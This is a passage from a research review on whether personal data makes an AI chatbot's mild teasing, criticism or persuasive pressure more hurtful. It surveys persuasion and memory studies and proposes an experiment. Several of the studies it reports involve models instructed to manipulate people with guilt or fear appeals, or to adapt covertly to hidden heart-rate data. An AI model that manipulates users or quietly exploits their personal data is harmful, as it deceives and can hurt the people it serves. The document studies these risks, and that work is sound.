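The closest evidence for a jump comes from how people rate a model's guesses about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), people rated 215 inferences that a language model had drawn from their own chat histories. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, yet most participants found at least one inference distressing. Comfort averaged 4.82 for the 82 inferences that people rated lowest for both intrusiveness and surprise, and 1.74 for the 23 that were both intrusive and surprising.

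Those 23 are about 11% of the total. If each new inference had an independent 11% chance of being like them, ten inferences would include at least one about 68% of the time. This estimate is rough, because some people are more private than others and a company could screen out the worst guesses. But it suggests that the amount of data could matter even if most facts are harmless, because a longer history gives a chatbot more chances to find a hurtful one. The participants judged inferences presented for inspection, and a joke based on one might feel better or worse.

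### Facts about the wrong person

Personal data can also be wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could keep a ten-cent bonus or share it among the charities. People wrote three of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other three. Each set of three had one generic post, one suited to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited to the opposite sort of person. For example, an older, religious, conservative man might get a post meant for a young, liberal woman with no religion.

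In the first experiment, correctly personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and falsely personalized posts raised less. In the second, correctly personalized posts raised the most, at 13.7% of the bonus per post, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for falsely personalized ones. Only the advantage of correct over false personalization appeared in both experiments.

Ratings were more consistent. In both experiments, people found GPT-4.5's falsely personalized posts less persuasive than its generic ones (d = 0.34 in the first), but they didn't rate mismatched posts by human writers any lower. This may be because GPT-4.5 made its tailoring more obvious.

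The result of such an experiment depends heavily on the control group. Hackenburg and Margetts also had GPT-4 write some messages from false facts about the reader. These persuaded people by 3.1 points, compared with 4.8 for messages based on accurate facts and 6.2 for messages that used no personal data. Accurate data therefore appears to help if the control uses false data, but to hurt if the control is generic, although chance could explain either difference. Researchers need both a generic control and one in which the model gets another person's data, so that its output looks personal but doesn't fit the reader.

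Data that doesn't match the person could make a remark hurt less or more. A jibe about someone else's habits may fall flat, like the oatmeal joke Ulanoff got from Grok, or it may insult the person with a stereotype. The experiment by van Schie and colleagues also suggests that a false criticism can hurt more than an accurate one.

### Data the user doesn't know about

People in these experiments mostly gave their data knowingly, by filling in a form or typing to a chatbot. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied data that people didn't know a chatbot was getting. Their 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held.

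In two of the conversations, GPT-4 Turbo received sensor readings after each of the person's turns. It also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it got neither. Participants had one conversation of each kind before the researchers told them about the sensing and one of each afterwards.

Before disclosure, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without, a difference of 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Afterwards the difference was 0.33 points, which could be chance. Across the study, people shifted towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without. This effect on opinions did not detectably shrink after disclosure, but 24 people are too few to rule out a decrease.

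The heart rates themselves may have had little effect. In a preliminary test, judges saw the chatbot adapting to emotion in 99.6% of cases when it had both the data and the instructions, 15.1% with the instructions alone and 2.8% with the data alone. A model can apparently have personal data and hardly use it. The main experiment did not test the instructions alone, or the instructions with someone else's heart rate, so it could not isolate the effect of a person's own data. GPT-4 Turbo also asked fewer questions when it had the heart-rate data, and its more assertive manner might have persuaded people whatever their heart rates were.

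The smaller advantage after disclosure is just as hard to interpret, because the informed conversations always came last. People may have reacted to the disclosure, or they may have been tired of arguing. Wei and colleagues also measured negative mood, which was slightly higher with sensing (P = 0.050, uncorrected for the number of tests). This is weak evidence that hidden data can make a conversation less pleasant.

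If the hidden advantage is real, personal data can strengthen a message by shaping its wording, even when the recipient doesn't feel known. These users have no reason to discount the message and no chance to correct the data. A tease that uses personal data without revealing it might seem like a lucky guess or uncanny insight. Once the user learns where it came from, the same tease might feel like surveillance or be easier to dismiss.

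Users may learn little from being told that their data is in use. After disclosure, one participant knew about the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues told their chatbot to use people's data only implicitly so that it wouldn't seem intrusive. They found partial support for an effect on 113 people's decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment.

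### Four scales for the dose

Amount, relevance, sensitivity and awareness can each change while the others stay the same, so it makes sense to measure them separately.

| Scale | Low end | High end | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The model reads no facts about the user | It reads dozens | Count the separate facts in the text the model reads for that reply |
| Relevance to the remark | The remark would be the same without the fact | The remark depends on the fact | Remove the fact and have the model write the remark again several times |
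| Sensitivity | The user would tell anyone | The user would hate to hear a joke about it | Ask the user beforehand, among questions on other subjects |
| Awareness | The user doesn't know the model has the fact | The user knows that the remark used it | Ask the user afterwards what they think the model knew |

Suppose a model tells a user, "You should ring your mother today." It could have read five hundred facts about the user's cooking and used none of them, so the dose of personal data would be high if measured by amount but zero if measured by relevance. Another model might write the same sentence after reading only that the user and her mother haven't spoken since a funeral. That one fact is highly relevant and probably very sensitive.

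The awareness scale differs from the others because there is no obvious reason to expect more harm at one end than the other. It also has to record what the user believes, even if the belief is wrong.

In everyday use, a longer chat history tends to contain more facts about the user, including more sensitive facts and more that the user has forgotten typing. If a survey found that long-standing users were more easily hurt by a chatbot's teasing, we couldn't tell from this which of these differences was responsible, or whether those users had grown attached to the chatbot.

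## How to test whether personal data raises the harm

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that could settle whether personal data makes mild teasing, criticism or pressure from an AI more harmful, but researchers have developed much of the method for other purposes. One group had an AI model rate the same advice with and without information about the user. Another counted how often a model used manipulative techniques and separately measured how many people changed their minds. Neither group studied teasing or varied the personal data behind messages that real people read, but both methods can be adapted to do so.

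### Rating the same answer with and without a profile

Using spare cash to pay off a loan early is sensible for someone with savings, but not for someone who then won't have enough left for rent. An AI judge, a language model that rates another model's answers, usually sees only the conversation, so it can't tell these two people apart. This is called context-blind judging. In context-aware judging, the judge also reads a profile of the user.

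Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Safe for Whom?*. They put 48 questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts but without personal details, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. The judge, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

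Without a profile, the judge rated the answers at about 5 (safe). When given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers at about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users of medium vulnerability, ratings of health advice fell by about a point and ratings of financial advice hardly changed. For users of low vulnerability, the ratings stayed the same or rose.

The researchers tested whether users could close this gap by mentioning their circumstances. They added one, three or five personal facts to each question. This raised the context-aware rating for highly vulnerable users from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the context-blind rating. Adding the facts that professionals thought most relevant to safety worked no better than adding those that users said they would mention, and the two lists largely overlapped.

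The size of these gaps is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not formally validate the judge against human experts. They also studied advice, which can harm someone who follows it, whereas a tease can harm someone as soon as they read it.

A judge could rate a joke about unpaid bills twice, once with the profile of someone in debt and once without it. But a bleak profile might make the judge mark down any reply, so the judge should also rate a neutral reply both ways. Suppose the profile lowers the joke's rating from 6 to 3 and the neutral reply's from 7 to 6. Then only two of the three points the joke lost would reflect what it means for this user.

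Some LLM judges may barely use the profile. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Explaining recent slang raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on messages that used it. But when the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept to their own. A judge that has learned to treat jokes about hobbies as harmless might likewise keep doing so, even if the profile shows that the user has just lost a business that began as a hobby.

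Outsiders are also poor at reading feelings. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, then had other people and five AI models label the same posts. Agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI models did better than the human raters on most emotions, and giving the models the writer's age, gender and race helped only slightly.

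In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges tried to predict whether users had liked parts of a personalized research tool's output. The judges were given the same material as the users, but did no better than always guessing the more common answer. An AI judge may be useful for picking out remarks for review, but to measure hurt, researchers will have to ask the people who received the remarks.

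### Counting techniques and measuring their effects

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. It distinguishes a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques) from its efficacy (how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour).

Participants rated their view on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly arguing for one side. The model had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, with half of these people, and to argue for its side without deception with the other half.

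Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment for a trial of a supplement. The funds, the supplements and the organisation behind the petition were fictitious.

An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The table shows how many people switched sides among those who initially opposed the side they heard.

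| Share who switched sides | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, the model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when told to, but the difference in effect, between 46% and 49%, could easily be chance. Counting manipulative replies would therefore have been a poor way to estimate their effect. Similarly, a chatbot that teases twice as often may not do twice the harm, so researchers need to measure frequency separately from the harm each instance does.

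People were less likely to move towards the model's view in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear. This is only a correlation, and the model may have made these appeals when people were already resisting.

Subtle remarks are also hard to count. The judge labeled about 95% of clear examples correctly, but on a set chosen to include borderline cases, it matched ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time. In a small additional check, experts agreed weakly with the judge and not at all with the ordinary people. Teasing is at least as ambiguous as an appeal to guilt, so researchers would need to report how well their judge does on borderline cases.

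Most comparisons also showed a significant difference between India and the other two countries. Customs around teasing vary too, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

### A proposed experiment

The proposed design below borrows from both methods. Its main purpose is to fill in all four cells of the comparison used to calculate potency, the extra hurt that a mild output causes over a neutral message.

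1. **Collect the facts.** Two weeks ahead, participants write down twenty facts about their habits, plans, work and family. Among questions on other subjects, they rate how much they would mind a joke about each fact, and they can put any fact off limits.
2. **Assign the data.** Software randomly gives the chatbot no personal facts, one, five or twenty of the participant's own facts, or five facts from another participant. The last of these is a borrowed profile.
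3. **Start an ordinary task.** The participant asks the chatbot for help with planning the week. The chatbot first lists the facts it has, so that people know what it is working from.
4. **Send the message.** The chatbot's last reply contains either a tease or a neutral remark. For half of the participants, the model writes the remark using the facts it has. The other half get stock lines that are the same for everyone.
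5. **Measure the effects.** Participants answer questions straight away and again over the next two weeks.

The neutral remark should use the same facts as the tease, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the joke with the effect of being reminded of those facts. If the tease is "Bookbinding, sourdough, Portuguese: which one are we giving up this week?", the neutral remark could be "Bookbinding, sourdough, Portuguese: which one shall we plan for this week?" Criticism and pressure need separate runs, because an average over teasing, criticism and pressure could hide a large effect of one of them.

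Each potency value in the table below comes from two groups of people, one that gets a tease and one that gets a neutral remark. Most comparisons therefore need four groups, but the wording effect needs eight and the dose-response curve needs six.

| Comparison of potency | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Own facts or none, with the model writing the remark | The whole change, from both wording and reception |
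| Own facts or none, with stock lines | The reception effect |
| The first of these changes minus the second | The wording effect |
| Five own facts or five borrowed facts, with the model writing | Whether the facts have to be true of the person |
| One, five or twenty own facts | The shape of the dose-response curve |

This design has some gaps. Because the chatbot lists its facts, the experiment can't show what happens when people don't know it has them. Testing that would take another group. The subtraction in the third row also assumes that the wording and reception effects simply add up. A stock line will fit some people by accident, so the first questionnaire should ask how well each line applies.

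The form of the data should stay the same throughout. *Tailored to you* found that survey answers and summaries of past chats differed in the size, and sometimes the direction, of their effects. If one group got a single survey answer and another got a long chat summary, a difference between them might come from the form of the data rather than the amount. The dose design has a precedent in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who combined five strengths of steering with memory switched on or off.

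A longer prompt can change what a model writes, even if the added text contains no personal data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) addressed this problem in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. It used the same 3,298 test questions in 13 conditions, which varied the user's profile separately from the conversation before the question. In some conditions, the prompt contained a long analytical conversation but no profile, which shows the effect of length alone. The proposed experiment could likewise add impersonal text to make prompts equally long in every group.

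None of this measures how often a model teases, criticizes or pressures users, because researchers decide in advance who gets a tease in the experiment. To measure that, they could run the model on thousands of ordinary requests, repeat each request with different amounts of personal data, and count how often each behavior occurs. Only the people who check the count would need to read the replies.

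### Whose profile to borrow

A borrowed profile works best if every message goes to two people. The model writes a tease using facts about one participant, and the software sends it to that person and to another participant. The two groups then read the same messages, so any difference in hurt comes from the readers, not the wording.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) points out that another user's history covers different subjects as well as different preferences, so swapping histories changes both at once. A randomly chosen stranger's history is therefore not always a suitable substitute. For example, someone who has never tried bookbinding may find a joke about it baffling. If the joke hurts them less than it would hurt a lapsed bookbinder, the reason could be the subject rather than the personal history.

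*Less Is Personal* (2026) used a graded series of controls. The closest one replaced a record from the user's profile with a similar record from another user, and the looser ones used random records or someone else's entire profile. A test of teasing could likewise send a tease about three abandoned hobbies to the person who gave them up, to someone who gave up three other hobbies, and to a random stranger. If the first two people were about equally hurt, a rough idea of what someone is like would be enough to cause the harm.

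A closely matched profile may also partly describe the person who gets it. Two checks from *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025) are worth copying. The study gave some people an AI that worked from a randomly assigned profile, and measured how much that profile differed from their real one. It also checked whether the AI's replies were personalized.

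Experiments with simulated users suggest what a borrowed profile might do. In *Ψ-Bench*, Han, Du and colleagues (2026) had language models try to persuade other language models that were playing people with detailed profiles. Across ten models, reading the person's true profile raised the persuasion score by 18% on average. For two of the models, the researchers also tried the least similar profile they had. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 4.47 out of 9 with no profile, 4.56 with the wrong one and 5.30 with the right one. Qwen3-8B scored 4.05, 3.74 and 4.80. In these tests, the facts had to be roughly right to help much.

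Borrowing real profiles creates a privacy problem because one participant reads facts about another. People would have to approve each fact for sharing, and they would probably hold back the sensitive ones. Researchers could replace those with invented facts of a similar kind, but the two groups would then no longer read identical messages.

### What to ask, and when

The main outcome should be hurt, rated from 0 to 10, and the researchers should commit to it in writing before they collect any data so that they can't pick a chance result afterwards. De Freitas and colleagues registered their farewell experiment in advance. They also showed each participant the exact message that participant had received and asked how they had felt just after reading it, with the rating scales in random order.

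Other measures would show what kind of harm the remark does. Participants can rate their mood before and after the conversation, and how confident they are that they will carry out their plans for the week. The second rating would pick up self-doubt, which someone might not describe as hurt. Participants should also rate how funny and how useful the remark was, since a painful remark can still do some good.

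Behaviour may show effects that people don't report. Researchers could record whether participants continue the conversation, delete the facts the chatbot has stored about them or drop a plan it teased them about. None of these is a clear sign of harm. Someone may drop a plan because the teasing discouraged them or because they realised the plan was bad, and people who are hurt may keep chatting.

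Follow-up matters because mild hurt may fade within minutes or return that evening. *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* describes experiments in which people played a virtual ball-tossing game and the other players left some of them out. In one experiment, negative thoughts and feelings about the experience lasted a median of about 11 hours, but the average was about 42 hours because a minority brooded for days. Researchers could therefore contact participants the next day, after three days and after two weeks to ask whether the chatbot's remark has come back to mind.

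An average can also hide the people who are hurt most. In the earlier invented example, a personal tease amused three people in four and badly hurt the fourth. It had the same average as a generic tease, but the average among the worst-affected tenth was 8 out of 10, compared with 2 for the generic tease. A report of the experiment should give the average for the worst-affected tenth beside the overall average for every group, including the people who got neutral messages, because some people will have had a bad day whatever the chatbot wrote.

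The worst-affected tenth, meaning the people with the highest scores after a tease, aren't necessarily those the tease affected most, since some would have scored high after a neutral message. The figure for this tenth is also less precise than the overall average, because in a group of 785 it is based on only about 78 people.

### How many people it would take

Statisticians call a change in potency an interaction, meaning that one effect depends on something else. According to *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, interactions are often modest, which makes them hard to detect, and the sample size needed to detect them depends on their shape.

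Suppose researchers want to detect a change in potency of 0.2 standard deviations, using the standard 5% significance threshold and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. With $n$ people in each of the four cells and scores measured in standard deviations, each cell's average has a variance of $1/n$. The change in potency adds and subtracts these four averages, so its variance is $4/n$ and its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is $2/\sqrt{n}$.

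For this power and threshold, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. That figure is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% power. So

$$0.2 = 2.8 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{4 \times 2.8^2}{0.2^2} \approx 785$$

For the interaction, this comes to 785 people per cell and 3,140 in all, which is four times the total for a simple comparison of two groups. That comparison involves only two averages, so detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 393 people per group, or 785 in all.

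*The 'No-Way' Interactions* explains the same rule in terms of cells. When an effect is present in one condition and disappears in another, testing the interaction takes at least twice as many people per cell as testing the effect alone, with twice as many cells. If the effect reverses instead, 30% to 50% more people per cell may be enough, according to the research-methods blog Data Colada. A reversal is possible here, for instance if people enjoy a tease that fits them and resent one that doesn't.

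The sample size needed depends on the size of the effect. Detecting a change of 0.5 standard deviations would take about 126 people per cell, but detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 3,140 per cell, or 12,560 in all. Nobody has measured the effect, so researchers would do better to choose the smallest change that would matter to a company or regulator than to guess the true one.

The full proposal has five data conditions, two kinds of message and two kinds of wording, which makes twenty cells. With 785 people in each cell, it would need 15,700 people, about 50% more than the DeepMind study.

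The experiment needs far fewer people if each person gets both a tease and a neutral message, in random order, because differences between people, such as how readily they use the top of the scale, then largely cancel out. If we assume that a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs about 393 people for each of the ten combinations of data and wording, or 3,930 in total. The two messages should be at least several days apart so that hurt from the first doesn't affect the response to the second. Getting both messages may also lead some people to work out what the experiment is about.

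These figures give 80% power for each separate comparison between two values of potency. The wording effect is the difference between two such comparisons, which doubles the variance, so the same numbers give only about a 50% chance of detecting a wording effect of 0.2. An 80% chance would take twice as many people. Using a stricter threshold because there are several comparisons would also take more people. A sensible first stage would be to run the four cells with five facts or none, with the model writing the remarks. If potency didn't change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a change that mattered, there would be less reason to run the rest.

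### From potency to total harm

The average harm per reply is frequency times potency, or $f \times p$, where $f$ is the share of replies that contain a mild output and $p$ is the potency of each mild output. In the following invented example, potency is in points on the hurt scale.

| Invented figures | Share of replies with a mild output | Potency | Harm per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal context | 10% | 1.0 | 0.10 |
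| With personal context | 20% | 1.5 | 0.30 |

Personal context raises the harm by 0.20 per reply, and this rise has three parts:

$$\underbrace{(0.20-0.10)\times 1.0}_{\text{frequency: }0.10} + \underbrace{0.10\times(1.5-1.0)}_{\text{potency: }0.05} + \underbrace{(0.20-0.10)\times(1.5-1.0)}_{\text{joint: }0.05} = 0.20$$

The first part is the change in harm if the model teased more often but each tease hurt as much as before, and the second is the change if each tease hurt more but the model teased no more often. The joint part exists only because both changed, so it can't be credited to either one.

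Separating frequency from potency helps in choosing a remedy. If the company returned teasing to its old rate of 10% of replies but left potency at 1.5, harm would be 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 per reply, which removes three quarters of the rise. If it instead returned potency to its old level of 1 but left teasing at 20% of replies, harm would be 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 per reply, which removes only half.

Multiplying average frequency by average potency can underestimate harm when the people who are teased most are also the most easily hurt. Suppose half of users are teased in 30% of replies, with a potency of 2.5, and the other half in 10% of replies, with a potency of 0.5. The averages are 20% and 1.5, which multiply to a harm of 0.30 per reply. But the actual harm is 0.75 per reply for the first half and 0.05 for the second, which averages 0.40. This could easily happen with real chatbots, because someone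 who writes about a long run of failures gives the model more to joke about and may also be easier to hurt. Researchers should therefore multiply frequency by potency within groups of similar users before averaging.

The formula leaves out any discomfort people feel because the chatbot has their data, since the subtraction used to calculate potency removes it. That discomfort could matter more than the teasing. If it added half a point to every reply, it would exceed the 0.20 rise in the example. The formula also assumes that the tenth tease hurts as much as the first, but the evidence on repeated criticism conflicts.

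### Protecting the people who take part

Akbulut and colleagues argue that experiments can't defensibly cause real harm, and they treat small effects on beliefs and choices as signs of larger risks. This approach is harder to use in experiments on hurt, because hurt is the outcome they measure. They have to use remarks that most people would shrug off, so they can't measure the worst harm that personal data might do.

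Participants should agree in advance that the chatbot may tease, criticise or press them using facts they have supplied. They don't have to know when it will happen or what the study is comparing. The warning may soften the effect, but using people's private facts this way without telling them would be hard to justify. If every group gets the same warning, the comparison between groups remains fair.

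The model can write its remarks in advance, so a person who can see the recipient's facts should also read each remark before it is sent. If this person blocks more remarks in the group with twenty facts than in the group with one, the experiment will understate the harm of using more data. The researchers should report how many remarks this person blocked in each group.

Screening should exclude people with recent bereavements, depression, thoughts of self-harm or serious debt. They are also among the people a careless remark is most likely to hurt, so a reassuring result would not apply to them. Context-aware judging could help estimate the harm to them. The experiment would produce thousands of remarks, each with a profile and a measured level of hurt, and researchers could check whether a judge that reads the profile predicts hurt better than one that doesn't. If it did, they could use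 it, with more caution, on profiles of people excluded from the experiment.

Researchers should set stopping rules before the first message. If a participant rates their hurt at 8 or more, the conversation could end and a member of staff could contact them. An independent committee could also review the results after every few hundred people and pause a group if more than 2% of its members were still upset the next day. These thresholds are only examples. If a group stops early after a run of bad results, its results will tend to overstate the harm, and the report should mention this.

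The usual safeguard is a debriefing, in which researchers explain at the end what they did and why, but it doesn't always undo the harm. Miketta and Friese (2019), in *Debriefed but still troubled?*, gave people false feedback about their intelligence, or about how attractive and likeable they were. Those who got negative feedback still felt worse than others after a written or personal debriefing. All the versions helped somewhat, and an extensive personal debriefing worked best, but some effects on people's feelings lasted two weeks or more. In the ball-tossing experiments, people who had been left out were still in a worse mood after the debriefing than those who had been included (d = 0.67 for negative mood).

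The content of the debriefing seems to matter. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) describe an early experiment in which false feedback continued to influence people after they learned that researchers had assigned it at random. A more detailed debriefing that discussed how this influence persists was more effective.

A tease based on true facts may be even harder to undo than false feedback. Researchers can tell people that false feedback was made up, but someone teased about three abandoned hobbies did abandon them. The debriefing can still explain that the model was instructed to tease, that the people it teased were picked at random, and that it would have found something to joke about in almost anyone's life. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. This experiment should also offer a conversation with a member of staff,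 and the contact after two weeks would show whether anyone needs more help.

### What simulated users can and can't do

Language models that play the part of users would avoid most of these problems and cost far less than people, but they are poor at imitating upset users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people, who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without complaint, and they rated the service more highly than real people did. On a scale of resemblance to human users, the best simulated user scored 76, while people compared with other people scored 93.

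More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, so this problem may persist as models improve. Simulations can also be less accurate for some people than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

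Distress is harder still to simulate. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) based its simulated users on documented cases and had clinically trained raters check them, but acknowledges that these users can't reproduce the full dynamics of real distress. In the human check for *Ψ-Bench*, five people held 50 conversations with a model, and simulated versions of the same people held matching conversations. Scores for the real and simulated people correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50. The scores measured persuasion and conversation quality, and there is no reason to expect a closer match for hurt.

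Simulated users can also distort measurements of how often a model manipulates. In DeepMind's simulated conversations about policy, 64.5% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model was instructed to manipulate, and 22.3% did when it had a goal but no such instructions. Both rates are more than twice those in conversations with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think this is probably because real and simulated people converse differently.

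Before any person takes part, researchers can run thousands of simulated conversations to check whether the model uses the facts it has, whether its teases stay mild and whether it mixes up two profiles. They can also roughly estimate how often it teases without instructions, then check that estimate against conversations that real users have agreed to share.

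## What a model should be allowed to remember and retrieve

Companies that give chatbots a memory already have to decide which facts about a user to keep and when a model may read them, without the results of such experiments.

One principle for these decisions is contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law-review article. The idea is that people share information under the rules of a particular setting, and those rules still matter when someone wants to use the information elsewhere. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) describes a privacy violation under this theory as a flow of information that goes against society's norms, so using a fact can be wrong even if the fact isn't secret.

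Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot in March that her father has died and asks for help with the funeral notice. In May she asks it for blunt comments on a university application essay about the summers she spent on her father's allotment. The essay doesn't mention his death. A chatbot that remembers it might write, "Grief is doing the writing here, and it shows." That comment breaks the rules under which Ruth shared the fact, because she mentioned the death to get a notice written, not as evidence about her prose.

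Most research on contextual integrity in chatbots concerns facts that reach the wrong person, such as a landlord. Here the fact only goes back to Ruth, who already knows it. The norms are also less settled, because some mourners would want the chatbot to take the death into account and others would hate it.

A company can set limits when the software writes the fact to memory, labels it or retrieves it, when the model reads it, and just before the reply goes to Ruth.

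### What gets written to memory

If the software never stores the death, no saved note can bring it into a comment on an essay two months later. Not storing such facts is the simplest limit, but chatbots mostly save information without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries that Tech Times UK reported on, which came from 80 users who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it. A search of the users' messages for requests such as "remember" or "note that" found one behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a request that the search could detect.

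Personal data, as the GDPR defines it, appeared in 28% of entries, and 7% contained data from its specially protected categories, most often health. More than half of the participants (54%) had at least one entry containing protected data. Psychological information appeared in 52% of entries. One example recorded that the user "has a fear of failure", particularly over major career decisions. A fact like that could make a mild joke about a job application hurt.

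These shares are rough. GPT-4o sorted the entries, and on a sample of 100 it agreed with human annotators about personal data 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88%. The participants were regular users, mostly men, and the entries were the older kind of saved note. But the notes were rarely invented, since 84% came directly from what the user had said.

According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive data such as race, religion or health unless the user asked. The death of Ruth's father doesn't fall into any of those categories, so software that relies on a list of sensitive subjects could store it as an ordinary family fact. If the software also searches past chats, it can still find the funeral notice.

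### Labels and searches

Software that does store the fact can label it with its date, its purpose and any limits on its use: "Father died in March. Told for the funeral notice. Don't raise it unless she does." The label can allow the model to use the fact in a thank-you letter to mourners but not in an essay. But the label has to be right, and the model has to follow it. Venkatachary lists overlooking corrections among Gemini's known faults, such as recommending a steakhouse a week after a user says they don't usually eat steak.

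Software can also sort memories by subject. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory*, by Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, investigates dividing the same memories into fixed subjects, changeable subjects or a two-level tree. Sorting can separate a note from another that explains it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives this as a reason for not using the CIMemories profiles in its main experiments, since many of their memories make sense only together. In Ruth's case, a folder about her writing might contain "Her father reads her drafts" while the note of his death is in a folder about family. A model that read only the first folder could suggest she show him the essay.

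Retrieval software usually looks for memories close in meaning to the request, so a request about an essay on Ruth's father could bring up a note about his death. A search that is better at matching meaning could make this unwanted result more likely.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of problem in *OP-Bench*, using 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 people. They ran six models without memory and with four memory systems, and marked them down for three faults: bringing in personal details that didn't belong, agreeing too readily with the user, and giving nearly the same answer to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26% to 61%.

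The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on two sets of questions that didn't call for personal details. The second set resembles Ruth's request, because its questions seem to be about the user's life but aren't.

| GPT-4o-mini's score out of 100 (higher is better) | Unrelated questions | Questions that only seem related |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Simple search of past conversations | 77.6 | 59.0 |
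| MemU, a more elaborate memory system | 38.0 | 37.4 |

The memory systems retrieved many memories even when none was relevant, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Hu and colleagues also tried filtering or compressing the memories before the model read them, but this helped only partly and often made the useful personalization worse.

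### Whether a model can ignore what it has read

A company could instead let the model read everything and rely on it to use only what is appropriate. This is the most flexible of these limits and the only one that lets the model writing the reply be tactful, but it depends on that model's ability to ignore the rest.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, measured that ability with a benchmark called RPEval. A model is given a request and a stored preference, and must judge whether the preference should be ignored, play a part or decide the answer. For example, it should ignore a user's preference for music with a strong rhythm when the user asks for something to fall asleep to. When the preference should have been ignored, people judged correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for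 the small model Qwen2.5-7B, even though the prompt explicitly told the models to judge whether the memory applied.

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this. That fits the three larger models, but the smallest one did worst. They also describe a promising remedy, in which the software infers what the user would probably have typed if they had wanted the memory used. It fixed about 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a commercial assistant. By this reasoning, if Ruth had wanted her bereavement considered, she would probably have mentioned it.

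*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing formal messages for users whose stored preferences included humour and emojis. Ten models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences that didn't suit the message. One user had a stored preference for a comedian's perspective, and a model told a tenant-screening company that the user's rental history was "about as empty as a salad bar at a donut convention". The tease is mild, but the company receiving it might decide whether the user gets a flat.

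A simple instruction to apply preferences only where they were appropriate made a large difference for some models:

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

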